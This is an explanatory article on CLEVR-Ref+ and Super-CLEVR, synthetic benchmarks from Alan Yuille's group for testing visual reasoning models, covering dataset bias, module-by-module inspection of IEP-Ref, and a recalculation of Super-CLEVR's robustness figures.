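# CLEVR-Ref+ and Super-CLEVR: how Alan Yuille's group used artificial scenes to diagnose visual reasoning models

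## Why the group tests models on artificial scenes

CLEVR-Ref+ and Super-CLEVR are collections of computer-generated images and sentences for testing visual reasoning models, which have to combine information from an image and a sentence. Alan Yuille's research group at Johns Hopkins University built both with outside collaborators. *CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a model a phrase and checks which objects it picks out. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes one feature of the test data at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. Neither collection contains photographs, and that choice needs some justification because most people who want a machine to understand images want it to understand photographs.

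### The two tasks, and how CLEVR works

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. For a picture of coloured blocks and the question "How many red things are there?", the answer should be a number. A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one or more objects in an image. The corresponding task is to locate those objects, either with a box or by marking their pixels. Liu and colleagues use the example "Woman to the left of the red suitcase". A sensible procedure would find the suitcases, keep the red one, and look to its left for a woman.

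A model may give a wrong answer in either task because it failed to recognise the suitcase, confused left with right, or lacked some piece of everyday knowledge, and a score on photographs doesn't distinguish these causes. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built a dataset to separate them, and both Johns Hopkins datasets follow its design.

The CLEVR generator starts from a random description of a scene with three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, in shiny metal or matte rubber, and in one of eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. The graphics program Blender then turns the description into a picture, with small random shifts of the lights and camera. Because the generator placed every object, it has an exact record of what each one is and where it sits, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

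The questions come from 90 templates, or "families", each with about four alternative wordings. Each question has a functional program, the sequence of elementary steps that leads to the answer. The generator fills in the blanks of a template, runs the program on its record of the scene to get the correct answer, and writes out the sentence. It rejects a question such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if several cubes fit the description, or if the scene has only one cube, which would make the sphere irrelevant. Johnson and colleagues produced about a million questions on 100,000 images this way.

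One of their examples is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", for a scene with a small brown cube in front, a gray cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The program runs as follows.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the whole scene | Both cubes and the cylinder |
| 2 | Filter by shape: cylinder | The cylinder |
| 3 | Confirm that exactly one object remains | The cylinder |
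| 4 | Relate: find everything behind it | The large cube |
| 5 | Filter by shape: cube | The large cube |
| 6 | Confirm that exactly one object remains | The large cube |
| 7 | Query its colour | Brown |

Johnson and colleagues chose this example because a model can answer correctly without following every step. Both cubes are brown, so a model that skips steps 2 to 4 and reports the colour of either cube also gets the answer right. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model went through the intended steps, even in a scene this simple.

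The program does help sort the failures. Johnson and colleagues tested six methods and found that the strongest, a network that uses attention to weight some parts of the image more than others, was fairly good at reporting an object's colour or size. But when a question required comparing an attribute of two objects ("Is the cube the same size as the sphere?"), every method scored about 50%, no better than chance. In another experiment, they trained models on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them on scenes with the two sets of colours swapped. The strongest model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres, which had all eight colours throughout, hardly changed. It would be difficult to run that experiment with photographs.

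### Dataset bias

Dataset bias is a regularity in a dataset that lets a model score well without doing the intended reasoning. People who write questions about photographs tend to ask "What covers the ground?" when the ground is covered in snow, so a model can learn to answer "snow" without examining the picture. CLEVR's name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

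Evidence of the same problem in referring expressions prompted CLEVR-Ref+. In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) studied Google-Ref, a standard dataset of about 26,000 photographs. For each photograph, a model receives boxes around the objects and has to choose the one that a phrase describes. The researchers deleted the phrase from every training and test item and retrained a leading model on the images alone.

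| | Correct with one guess | Correct with two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, image and phrase | 70.5% | 92.6% |
| Same model, image only | 41.1% | 73.1% |
| Random choice | 20.4% | 40.3% |

Even without a phrase describing which object to look for, the model was right twice as often as chance. Cirik and colleagues traced this to how the dataset was built. Its makers had boxed an object only where the image held several of the same type, presumably so that the phrase would be needed to pick it out. But some types of object rarely appear in groups, so they almost never became targets. Of the 90 object categories, 43 were the target less than 1% of the times they appeared, and a model can learn to rule these out in advance.

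The phrase still mattered, since the model lost almost thirty points without it, but its grammar mattered much less. When Cirik and colleagues trained the model on phrases with the words in random order, it lost only three points. It lost less than two with only nouns and adjectives, although its designers had built it specifically to represent relationships between objects. These small losses may reflect the dataset rather than an inability to use word order. In a human study of the same dataset, also called RefCOCOg, *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2020) found that 83.7% of the test items can be solved from the words in any order. How well a model handled grammar would therefore barely affect its score.

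Designers can reduce this bias by having a generator sample scenes and questions until the possible answers are about equally common, but this does not always work. When Johnson and colleagues ran their own version of the missing-input test on CLEVR, a network that received the questions without the images still answered 42% of the counting questions correctly. Small counts are bound to be more common than large ones when a scene holds at most ten objects. Artificial data can be biased too, but CLEVR's designers could measure the bias by question type and explain most of it.

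### The combinatorial argument

Yuille and Chenxi Liu, who also worked on CLEVR-Ref+, see a more fundamental problem than biases like the one in Google-Ref, which better collection methods might in time remove. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (2019), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient that condenses a longer opinion paper, they argue that the set of possible images is combinatorially large. If a scene is made by choosing objects from a dictionary and arranging them, the number of possible scenes grows exponentially with the number of objects. It grows further because objects can hide parts of each other and appear against any background. Even in CLEVR's simple world, filling ten fixed positions with any of the 96 kinds of object allows about 6.6 × 10^19 scenes.

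Researchers usually train and test a model on separate random samples of images. Yuille and Liu argue that no such sample, however big, can represent the full range of possible images, so a model's average score on it may mean little. They allow for exceptions such as medical scans, which vary much less than street scenes because the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

Their example comes from *UnrealCV* (Qiu and Yuille, 2016), which introduced a plug-in that lets researchers control the camera, lights and objects in scenes made with a video-game engine. Qiu and Yuille pointed a virtual camera at a sofa from different directions and ran Faster-RCNN, a widely used object detector, on the images. Its average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, varied between 0.1 and 1.0 with the viewpoint. From one direction, it was 1.0 with the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal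 and 0.1 at 60 degrees. People could easily spot the sofa from every position. Qiu and Yuille suspected that the detector's training photographs, from the PASCAL collection (the essay gives ImageNet, another collection), favoured certain viewpoints. The mean over the 14 viewpoints from which the sofa was visible works out at about 0.60, so a reader who saw only the mean would miss both extremes. The test used one sofa in one room, so it shows that viewpoint can greatly affect detection but not how often it does.

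The argument needs some statistical tightening, because the size of a set does not by itself make an average unreliable. Ten thousand images drawn at random are enough to estimate a model's mean accuracy to within about one percentage point, whether they come from a set of a million or 10^19. The stronger argument is that photographs are not a random sample of the world. Photographers choose their subjects and angles, so a score on their pictures is weak evidence of how a model would handle the angles they avoided. An average also gives almost no weight to rare events, including the ones that matter most. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019) imagine testing a self-driving car on a million ordinary road images and one image of a baby in front of the car. A policy of always driving on would score 99.9999%.

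### Two remedies and a limit

One remedy that Yuille and Liu propose is a compositional model, which represents a scene as parts that combine according to rules. It could learn the parts and rules from limited data and then apply them to combinations it has never seen, such as a cube in a colour it has seen on cylinders but never on cubes. They point to work on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, where compositional models did well and ordinary deep networks did much worse. They also cite the finding from CLEVR-Ref+ that the components of a modular model do the jobs their designers intended. A modular model carries out a functional program step by step, with a separate component for each kind of step, whereas a non-modular model combines image and text in one network without explicit steps. Yuille and Liu concede that compositional models are hard to train,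 because the right parts and rules have to be discovered and even the form of the rules is in dispute. Their judgement that deep networks "in their current forms" were unlikely to cope applies to the networks of 2019.

The other remedy changes the test, by looking for the worst case instead of the average one. Shu and colleagues, a team that included both Yuille and Liu, put this into practice. A standard test estimates the average loss

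$$E = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(f(x), y(x))\right]$$

where *f* is the model, *x* an image, *y* the correct label and *L* a penalty for error. Their "adversarial examiner" estimates

$$E_{\text{examiner}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{s} L(f(g(z,s)), y(z))\right]$$

Here *z* is a three-dimensional object, *s* is a choice of lighting and camera settings, and *g* is the graphics program that turns the two into an image. The average is now taken over objects only, and each object is scored at the settings where the model does worst. Trying every setting is impossible, so the examiner searches for these settings, using the model's earlier mistakes to choose what to show it next.

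For each of 55 classes, Shu and colleagues chose the object that the model recognised most confidently. Under random settings, AlexNet, an early deep network, gave the correct class an average probability of 64%. After 500 rounds of an examiner that used reinforcement learning, that probability fell to 2%. For the newer ResNet34, it fell from 69% to 13%. A second search method, run for the same number of rounds, reduced the probabilities only to 25% for AlexNet and 46% for ResNet34. The worst case an examiner finds therefore depends on its search method, and a better search might find a worse one.

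Both the sofa test and the examiner depend on having a short list of things to vary, which Yuille and Liu accept is a serious restriction. In stereo vision, the estimation of depth from two views, researchers have a list of known hazards and can use computer graphics to test each one. For most visual tasks, Yuille and Liu warn, "it will be very hard to identify a small number of hazard factors" that a tester could isolate. They suggest letting an adversary make larger changes to a scene, such as covering part of an object, but admit that extending this to combinatorial data remains very challenging.

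CLEVR-Ref+ and Super-CLEVR each isolate a small number of factors. Super-CLEVR varies four features of its images and questions and reports mean accuracy for each setting. CLEVR-Ref+ reports mean accuracy for models that draw boxes and mean intersection over union (IoU) for models that mark pixels. IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Neither team searches for the worst case. In an undated talk, *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille objects to "finite-sized balanced annotated datasets" and asks for examiners that adapt to the model they are testing. His group's two datasets are, by default, finite, balanced and annotated. They can tie a drop in accuracy to a feature that the designers chose to vary, but a weakness that appears only when some other feature changes will not show up in the score.

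## CLEVR-Ref+: finding the described object and checking each step

CLEVR-Ref+ keeps CLEVR's scenes, but the model must mark the described object with a box or a pixel mask instead of giving an answer in words. Liu and colleagues wanted to reduce dataset bias and to check whether a model goes through the right steps to reach its answer. Masks suit the second aim because nearly every step in a program should produce a set of objects in the image, which a mask can show.

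### From questions to phrases

CLEVR-Ref+ has 70,000 training images and 15,000 each for validation and testing, with ten phrases per image. Most of the phrases are shortened CLEVR questions. "How many cyan cubes are there?" becomes "The cyan cubes", and its program loses the final Count step. Liu and colleagues dropped the questions that compare two groups of objects because the phrases inside them add no new pattern. As in CLEVR, the generator runs the program to get the correct answer, then projects it onto the image as a box or a mask. If one object hides part of another, the box or mask covers only the visible part. The generator can do the same after any intermediate step, which would take a great deal of hand labelling on photographs.

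CLEVR's templates were meant for asking questions, so Liu and colleagues looked for kinds of description that the templates lacked. They counted the words in RefCOCO+, a collection of phrases that people wrote about photographs, and sorted the frequent ones into categories. CLEVR-Ref+ adds two categories that were missing from CLEVR and easy to define in a program. Ordinal terms, as in "The second woman from left", appeared in 5.8% of the RefCOCO+ phrases, and visibility terms, as in "The barely seen backpack", in 4.6%. CLEVR-Ref+ counts an object as partially visible if other objects cover more than 20% of its box, and as fully visible if they cover none of it. Words for actions, such as "standing" and "holding", appeared in 10.3% of the phrases, but they don't apply to scenes of cubes and spheres. The wording in CLEVR-Ref+ is stiffer than a person's, as in "The first one of the big brown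 thing(s) from right".

The other important change makes it harder to find the target from its attributes alone. CLEVR's generator decides independently, with even odds, whether to mention each of an object's colour, material, size and shape, so it mentions at least two of them 11 times out of 16. Few objects in a scene fit such a detailed description. Suppose that a scene has two small yellow cylinders and the phrase is "the small yellow cylinder left of the sphere". A model that ignores the sphere still has an even chance of being right. Liu and colleagues found that their models could exploit this quite easily. Their generator counts how many objects would fit each combination of attributes, picks one of those counts at random, and then picks a combination that gives that count. Descriptions that fit many objects therefore come up more often, and a model needs the rest of the phrase to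 choose between those objects.

This should reduce the bias, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much remains. They could have measured it with an image-only test like the one Cirik and colleagues ran on Google-Ref. The instructions for building *InstanceBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for marking the object that a phrase describes, address the same concern by ruling out any easier cue that would make the intended reasoning unnecessary.

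### Four models compared

Liu and colleagues tested three existing models and one of their own. SLR and MAttNet are detection models, which receive a set of candidate boxes and choose one. SLR combines a network that generates descriptions with one that matches descriptions to objects, while MAttNet scores each box on its subject, its location and its relationships to other objects. RMI, an earlier segmentation model from Yuille's group, reads the phrase word by word, updating its estimate of the mask. Liu and colleagues adapted their new model, IEP-Ref, from IEP, a modular model for VQA. IEP-Ref also produces masks, and it is the only one of the four that translates the phrase into a functional program and runs it.

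The detection and segmentation scores are not comparable because they use different measures and come from different sets of phrases. SLR and MAttNet can return only one box, so Liu and colleagues tested them on the phrases that pick out a single object, about 32% of the total. They tested RMI and IEP-Ref on all the phrases.

| Model | Measure | Attributes only | Two spatial relations | Same attribute | Overall |
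|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLR | Accuracy | 0.627 | 0.570 | 0.444 | 0.577 |
| MAttNet | Accuracy | 0.566 | 0.634 | 0.454 | 0.609 |
| RMI | IoU | 0.822 | 0.736 | 0.251 | 0.561 |
| IEP-Ref, predicted programs | IoU | 0.920 | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.806 |
| IEP-Ref, true programs | IoU | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.647 | 0.816 |

Liu and colleagues take IEP-Ref's large lead over RMI as a sign that modeling how a phrase is composed matters. But IEP-Ref also had the advantage of being trained on functional programs, which RMI was not. Its IoU was still 0.760 when it was trained with only 9,000 programs instead of 700,000.

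In *Mind the Context* (2021), Akula, Gella and colleagues trained several other models on CLEVR-Ref+, including MAC, which reasons in a series of attention steps but has no explicit program. MAC scored 77.4% on the full test set, and IEP-Ref scored 78.2%. (The paper calls the measure accuracy, but the IEP-Ref figure matches the IoU of 0.782 that Liu and colleagues report for the same number of training programs.) A model can evidently get close to IEP-Ref without carrying out a program, which means much of RMI's deficit must come from something other than the lack of a program.

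### Ordinals, shared attributes and new combinations

All four models had trouble with ordinal terms. Liu and colleagues' conference poster lists these scores for phrases that describe an object only by its own attributes.

| Model | Measure | Without an ordinal | With an ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLR | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| MAttNet | Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| RMI | IoU | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| IEP-Ref | IoU | 0.97 | 0.69 |

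These figures also explain why, in the earlier table, MAttNet does worse on attributes alone, supposedly the easiest category, than on phrases with two spatial relations. Its mean of 0.566 implies that about 96% of the attribute-only phrases it was tested on contained an ordinal, compared with about one in seven for the segmentation models. An ordinal such as "the second cube from the left" always picks out one object, so ordinals are concentrated in the single-object phrases. The detection scores in this category therefore mostly measure how well a model handles ordinals.

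The other weakness is the "same attribute" relation, as in "The large block(s) that have the same color as the metal sphere". A model has to find the sphere, work out its colour, and then look for that colour elsewhere. RMI's IoU fell from 0.736 on phrases of similar length with two spatial relations to 0.251 on these phrases, and IEP-Ref's fell from 0.908 to 0.647. Liu and colleagues suspect that ordinals and shared attributes are both hard because they depend on the whole scene, not just the area around one object. Longer chains of spatial relations made little difference, with RMI scoring 0.713 for one relation, 0.736 for two and 0.715 for three.

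Liu and colleagues also repeated CLEVR's test of unseen combinations, in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. The detection models lost very little accuracy, while the segmentation models lost more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detection models had learned to recombine attributes. They may be right, but the detection models also had an easier task, because they only had to choose among ready-made boxes. If ordinals are as common in the detection models' test phrases as the figures above imply, colour may also have mattered less for those models. IEP-Ref was among the models that lost more, so having a separate module for each step did not prevent a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar objects.

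### One phrase through IEP-Ref

One example phrase on the poster refers to all other objects the same size as "the partially visible rubber thing(s)". IEP-Ref processes it in three stages.

1. An LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, translates the phrase into a program: take the scene, filter by material, filter by visibility, confirm that one object remains (Unique), and find the other objects of the same size.
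2. A pretrained image network turns the picture into a 20 × 20 grid, and two further layers reduce this to 128 numbers per cell. Each module in the program receives a grid of this shape and passes on another.
3. A final module called Segment turns the last grid into a mask of 320 × 320 pixels.

Leaving out constant terms, a module with one input computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \text{ReLU}\left(h_{\text{in}} + W_2 * \text{ReLU}(W_1 * h_{\text{in}})\right)$$

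where *h* is a grid, the asterisk is a convolution, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weights that the module learns. The formula is the same for a module that filters by rubber and one that looks to the left. Nothing in the design makes the rubber module look for rubber. It has to learn its job in training, where the execution modules get feedback only on the final mask.

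To test whether the modules performed their intended functions, Liu and colleagues attached the trained Segment module to the output of each of the other modules. This is possible because all the grids have the same shape. It would not work for a VQA model, whose programs end in steps such as Count or Equal. Those steps discard the positions of objects, and the model is trained to output a word, so it never learns a component that turns grids into masks.

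The table below follows the example phrase, but the IoU figures are averages for each kind of step over the whole validation set.

| Step | What the mask should show | Mean IoU after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Every object | 0.96 |
| Filter by material: rubber | The rubber objects | 0.93 |
| Filter by visibility: partial | The partly hidden rubber object | 0.90 |
| Unique | The same object | 0.03 |
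| Same size | All other objects of that size | 0.72 |

### How strong is the proof?

Liu and colleagues call these results the first "direct and quantitative proof" that neural modules behave as intended. The evidence is good for most modules. The filters for colour, material, shape, size and visibility have mean IoUs between 0.89 and 0.93, and the spatial relations module has a mean of 0.90, even though none of them were trained on intermediate masks. The inspection also locates a fault in the ordinal filter. Its input grids have a mean IoU of 0.96 and its output grids have a mean of 0.67, so the errors on ordinal phrases arise largely in that module.

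Unique is the clear exception. It should pass on the object it receives, but the mean IoU falls from 0.69 to 0.03, and the mask usually looks most like everything except the right object. The information about the object can't be lost, because the score recovers to 0.90 when the next step is a spatial relation. It recovers less after the "same attribute" modules, to 0.72 for size, 0.71 for material, 0.57 for shape and only 0.28 for colour.

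Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network uses Unique to prepare its input for the following step. The result may be unreadable because Unique is always followed by another module, so Segment was never trained to decode its output, whereas it was often trained to decode the output of a filter or a relation. If that is right, a low IoU may only mean that Segment can't decode a grid. A high IoU shows that the right objects can be decoded from a grid, but not that later modules use that information. A stronger test would alter an intermediate grid, for instance by removing one object from it, and check whether the final mask changes accordingly. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

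Their other evidence comes from false-premise phrases, which describe nothing in the scene. Every training phrase matched at least one object. Liu and colleagues generated 10,000 phrases that matched none and checked whether IEP-Ref would return an empty mask. It did so somewhat more than a quarter of the time, and in somewhat more than a third of cases it marked eight or fewer of the 102,400 pixels. That is a respectable result for a kind of phrase absent from training, but Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that IEP-Ref "can correctly handle" such phrases, because it usually marked pixels even though no object matched.

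Program-based systems for photographs have had the same trouble. In *VIRO*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier systems on phrases that matched nothing in the picture, and the systems correctly rejected between 0.2% and 7.5% of them. Their own system, which checks the result of each step and stops if nothing passes, rejected 50.2%. They also tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model (a large pretrained model that takes images and text and answers in text). It rejected 47.3% when the instructions allowed for an empty answer and 3.1% when they didn't. A model's failure to reject a false premise may therefore reflect the answers it is allowed to give as much as how well it understands the phrase.

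### Later evidence on modular models

IEP-Ref's modules mostly worked correctly on the kinds of program they were trained on. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether modules also work in new arrangements. It pairs CLEVR's images with seven new sets of questions that combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. For example, CLEVR has questions with "or" and questions about objects of the same size, but none that combine the two. The models were trained only on ordinary CLEVR questions.

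One of them was the VQA model whose module design IEP-Ref inherits. Bahdanau and colleagues gave it the true program for each question, so it could not fail by misreading the words. Its accuracy was still only 44.8% on one set of "or" questions, compared with 94.4% on the most similar CLEVR questions, and it did worse on six of the seven sets than on familiar questions. They suspected that the grids passed between modules carry too much information, which would let modules depend on their usual neighbours. A new design that passes on a short list of numbers instead of a grid scored 91.5% on the same "or" questions, so the fault is in this type of module and not in modular models generally. But the new design makes the steps harder to inspect, because its shorter output no longer records where things are in the image and Segment could not draw anything from it.

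Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, applied a check like Liu and colleagues' to photographs. Their models had to decide whether a sentence about two photographs was true. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should select. The team then scored the modules with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly selected objects. One modular model judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable non-modular model, but its modules scored only 0.11, when the best possible score with the available boxes was 0.89.

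The main cause was a flexible Count module that could do the work of the modules before it. In one case it gave the correct count of three even though the module that should have found the objects had produced meaningless output. Subramanian and colleagues restricted the Count module, hid irrelevant words from each module, and pretrained some modules on labelled boxes. Together these changes raised the score to 0.47, while accuracy fell to 68.7%. The more faithful models were no better at handling new kinds of program.

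This result is much worse than IEP-Ref's, and photographs are only one possible reason. Another is that a true-or-false answer gives the modules very little feedback, whereas a mask specifies which objects belong in the answer. The training task may explain much of IEP-Ref's high scores, in which case they are weak evidence about modular models in general.

Akula and colleagues focused more on accuracy. In IEP-Ref, a module that filters by metal has no access to the rest of the phrase. Akula and colleagues let each module use relevant words from elsewhere in the phrase, and they merged similar modules, reducing the number from 60 to 15. The score on the full CLEVR-Ref+ test set rose from 78.2% to 83.1%. For models trained and tested only on single-object phrases, it rose from 51.5% to 60.0%. On CLOSURE, the new model scored 71.2%, compared with 59.8% for IEP-Ref.

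They then edited 500 test phrases by hand so that each described a different object from the original, for example by changing "rubber" to "metallic" and "left" to "right". IEP-Ref and the other baselines lost more than ten points on the edited phrases, while the new model lost less than five. These gains conflict with the aim of checking each step, because a metal filter that uses the rest of the phrase to narrow its choice may be performing part of another module's function, which Subramanian and colleagues tried to prevent by hiding words. Akula and colleagues show a few attention maps but report no IoU for the intermediate steps, so it is unclear whether their more accurate model is easier or harder to inspect.

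Step-by-step checking doesn't require a modular model, because a tester can ask for the result of each step. In *ReferFlow*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 current models an image and a description broken into ordered steps, and asked for boxes at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol got the final step right in 41.5% of cases but all the steps right in only 12.7%, so in at least 28.8% of cases it reached the correct final answer after an earlier mistake. The test covers only the boxes a model reports, whereas Liu and colleagues looked at what a model's modules pass to one another.

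## Super-CLEVR: changing one feature of the test at a time

Super-CLEVR returns from referring expressions to VQA. VQA models usually lose accuracy under a domain shift, when the test data differ from the training data. But two datasets tend to differ in many ways at once. A model that does well on CLEVR and badly on photographs may be struggling with the images, the length of the questions, or objects it has rarely seen. Li and colleagues set out to vary such features one at a time.

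### Vehicles and four factors

Super-CLEVR uses CLEVR's code but replaces the cubes, spheres and cylinders with 21 vehicle models in five categories: airplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorcycles. The 3D models have labelled parts, so a wheel or a door can have its own colour. The standard set contains 30,000 images with ten questions each, and every question has a functional program. All the reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested scored lower on Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR.

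The first factor is visual complexity. In the easy images, each vehicle has a single colour and material. The middle level gives some parts attributes of their own, and the hard level adds textures.

The second is question redundancy, the amount of unnecessary detail in a question. If a scene has only one bus, "What color is the bus?" is enough to identify it. Li and colleagues give "What color is the large bus?" as the standard version and "What color is the large bus behind the cyan car?" as the most redundant one.

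The third factor, concept distribution, is how often each kind of vehicle or attribute appears. In the unbalanced sets, the frequency of the concept ranked *i* is proportional to

$$a^{-i}$$

with *a* = 1.3 for a slight imbalance and *a* = 2.0 for a long-tailed one. When *a* is 2.0, each concept is half as common as the one ranked above it, so the first of 21 vehicles would make up about half the total. There are also three sets used only for testing, one with the common concepts, one with the rare concepts, and one with the long-tailed ranking reversed.

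The last factor is concept compositionality, or how freely concepts combine. In photographs, for example, bananas are usually yellow. Super-CLEVR controls such links with a 21 by 8 matrix that gives the probability of each vehicle-colour pairing. The pairings are random in the co-0 set, while vehicles in co-1 and co-2 tend to come in particular colours.

### Five models

Two of the five models, FiLM and mDETR, are non-modular. FiLM uses the question to adjust how a network processes the image. mDETR is a transformer pretrained on 1.3 million image-text pairs to detect the objects a text mentions.

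The other three models run a functional program. NSCL runs it on the objects detected in the image and learns a numerical representation of each concept from the answers. NSVQA first lists every object with its attributes and position, then runs the program on that list with ordinary code. Unlike IEP-Ref's modules, NSVQA's steps are fixed in advance, so its errors can come only from recognising the objects or translating the question.

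NSVQA's weakness is that it treats its best guess about each object as a fact. Li and colleagues designed the fifth model, P-NSVQA, to keep the uncertainty. It gives each object a probability of being the one described, starting at 1, and multiplies it by a new probability at every step. For a filter, this is the recogniser's confidence that the object has the attribute. For a spatial relation, it depends on position. The probability that an object at horizontal position *x* is to the left of a bus at *x*₀ is

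$$p_{\text{left}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.02\left[(x_0 - x) + 20\right]}}$$

This gives 0.92 for an object 100 pixels to the left of the bus and 0.17 for one 100 pixels to the right.

Suppose the question is "What size is the red truck left of the bus?" and the scene contains two other vehicles, with these made-up confidences.

| Vehicle | Left of the bus | Red | Truck | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
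| A, a red truck in poor light | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| B, a red sedan | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the recogniser gives A a 0.55 chance of being brown, NSVQA records it as brown. The filter for red then removes A, no objects remain, and the program fails. P-NSVQA picks A because its product is by far the larger, then reports A's size. The method helps less with counting, where P-NSVQA includes only objects that score above 0.7. It would answer zero if asked how many red trucks are to the left of the bus.

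On the standard set, P-NSVQA scored 95.76% and NSVQA 92.80%. The standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds were only 0.10 and 0.40 points, so the improvement is real. Li and colleagues ran the other experiments only once, so differences of about a point in those results are weak evidence.

### Measuring the loss

Relative Degrade is the share of its accuracy that a model loses under a domain shift. If a model scores *a* on the kind of data it was trained on and *b* on another kind,

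$$RD = \frac{a - b}{a}$$

Most factors have three versions of the data, so a model can be trained on each and tested on the other two. The paper's appendix defines the overall figure as the average of these six changes. P-NSVQA's accuracies for visual complexity illustrate this.

| Trained on | Tested on easy | Tested on middle | Tested on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.76% | 86.25% | 79.81% |
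| Middle | 95.98% | 95.76% | 86.47% |
| Hard | 96.37% | 95.11% | 95.36% |

The six changes are losses of 10.9%, 17.5%, 9.7% and 0.3% and gains of 0.2% and 1.1%. Their average is a loss of 6.2%, but Li and colleagues published 12.88%. Getting that figure requires adding the two changes for each training set, counting any net gain as a loss of the same size, and averaging the three totals. The same procedure reproduces the other published figures almost exactly, so all of them are about twice what the definition gives, or more.

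In the next table, the first number in each cell is the published one. The second is a recalculation from the published accuracies, keeping the signs and taking a true average. It does not appear in the paper. (Concept distribution has a slightly different formula, which compares accuracy on common and rare concepts.)

| Model | Visual complexity | Question redundancy | Concept distribution | Concept compositionality |
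|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 4.03 / 1.7 | 21.33 / 10.7 | 28.46 / 12.4 | 9.04 / 4.5 |
| mDETR | 9.81 / 3.7 | 19.05 / 9.5 | 36.34 / 17.8 | 9.45 / 4.7 |
| NSCL | 15.57 / 5.1 | 0.92 / 0.5 | 37.44 / 18.2 | 15.40 / 7.7 |
| NSVQA | 17.48 / 7.8 | 1.72 / 0.9 | 20.92 / 10.5 | 11.44 / 5.7 |
| P-NSVQA | 12.88 / 6.2 | 0.84 / 0.4 | 13.72 / 6.9 | 7.00 / 3.5 |

Li and colleagues' main conclusions still hold. P-NSVQA still loses least on three of the four factors, and the non-modular models still lose least on visual complexity. The only change in the rankings is that NSCL passes P-NSVQA on visual complexity, because NSCL gains more when the test images get easier, which is not much evidence of robustness. On the shifts to harder images alone, P-NSVQA loses 12.7% on average and NSCL loses 14.0%.

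### What hurt which model

The clearest result is for redundancy, which barely affects the modular models. For the two non-modular models, the averages hide a difference between adding redundancy and removing it. When mDETR was trained on the most redundant questions, its accuracy fell from 90.42% on similar questions to 66.28% on questions with no redundancy. When it was trained on the standard questions, its accuracy stayed between 80% and 84% on all three versions. Extra detail has little effect on a non-modular model that wasn't trained on it, but a model that has learned to rely on it loses accuracy when it is removed. FiLM relied on it heavily, scoring 71.47% when both training and test questions were highly redundant and 53.28% when both were standard.

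Li and colleagues attribute the modular models' advantage to the independence of their steps, which makes it harder to learn accidental links between questions and answers. That is plausible, but they also helped NSVQA and P-NSVQA by giving them the true programs, on the grounds that a simple network can translate more than 99% of the questions into programs correctly. They don't report how well such a network translates long questions after training on short ones, which is where a change in redundancy would be most likely to cause errors.

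Visual complexity is the only factor on which the non-modular models lose less accuracy than the modular ones. FiLM's small loss is weak evidence of this, because the model scored only 60% on easy images. mDETR is a better example. After training on easy images, it scored 93.36% on easy images and 79.71% on hard ones, while NSVQA scored 95.19% and 73.11%. P-NSVQA lost more accuracy than mDETR but scored about the same on hard images, at 79.81%.

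The paper suggests that simple reasoning modules may process visual information less well than a dense network. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues instead credit mDETR's stronger pretrained visual component and say that the object recogniser in the modular models could be improved. If the slides are right, the result mostly reflects which recogniser each model used, and a modular model with a better one might not have this weakness. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the models differ in pretraining as well as in structure.

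Changing the concept distribution reduced accuracy the most. After training on long-tailed data, NSCL scored 91.10% on a test set with the same imbalance but only 60.55% on the rare concepts. P-NSVQA scored 95.25% and 82.68% on the same two tests. NSCL reached 86.10% on the rare concepts after training on balanced data, so those vehicles and attributes are not inherently harder to recognise. Yet this balanced version scored only 85.33% on the long-tailed test set, so anyone using that test set alone would choose the version that does much worse on rare concepts. This is an example of the problem with average scores that Yuille and Liu described.

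### Did only the colours change?

The value of Super-CLEVR depends on each experiment changing only one factor. In the compositionality experiment, the images also seem to have become harder, judging by the published accuracies. The table shows how each model did after training on the standard images, which have medium complexity and random colours.

| Tested on | FiLM | mDETR | NSCL | NSVQA | P-NSVQA |
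|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard images (co-0) | 53.28% | 82.36% | 89.10% | 92.80% | 95.76% |
| Hard images | 53.11% | 79.94% | 78.66% | 79.71% | 86.47% |
| co-1 | 52.41% | 79.46% | 78.89% | 78.74% | 87.12% |
| co-2 | 52.96% | 80.03% | 78.40% | 77.85% | 87.19% |

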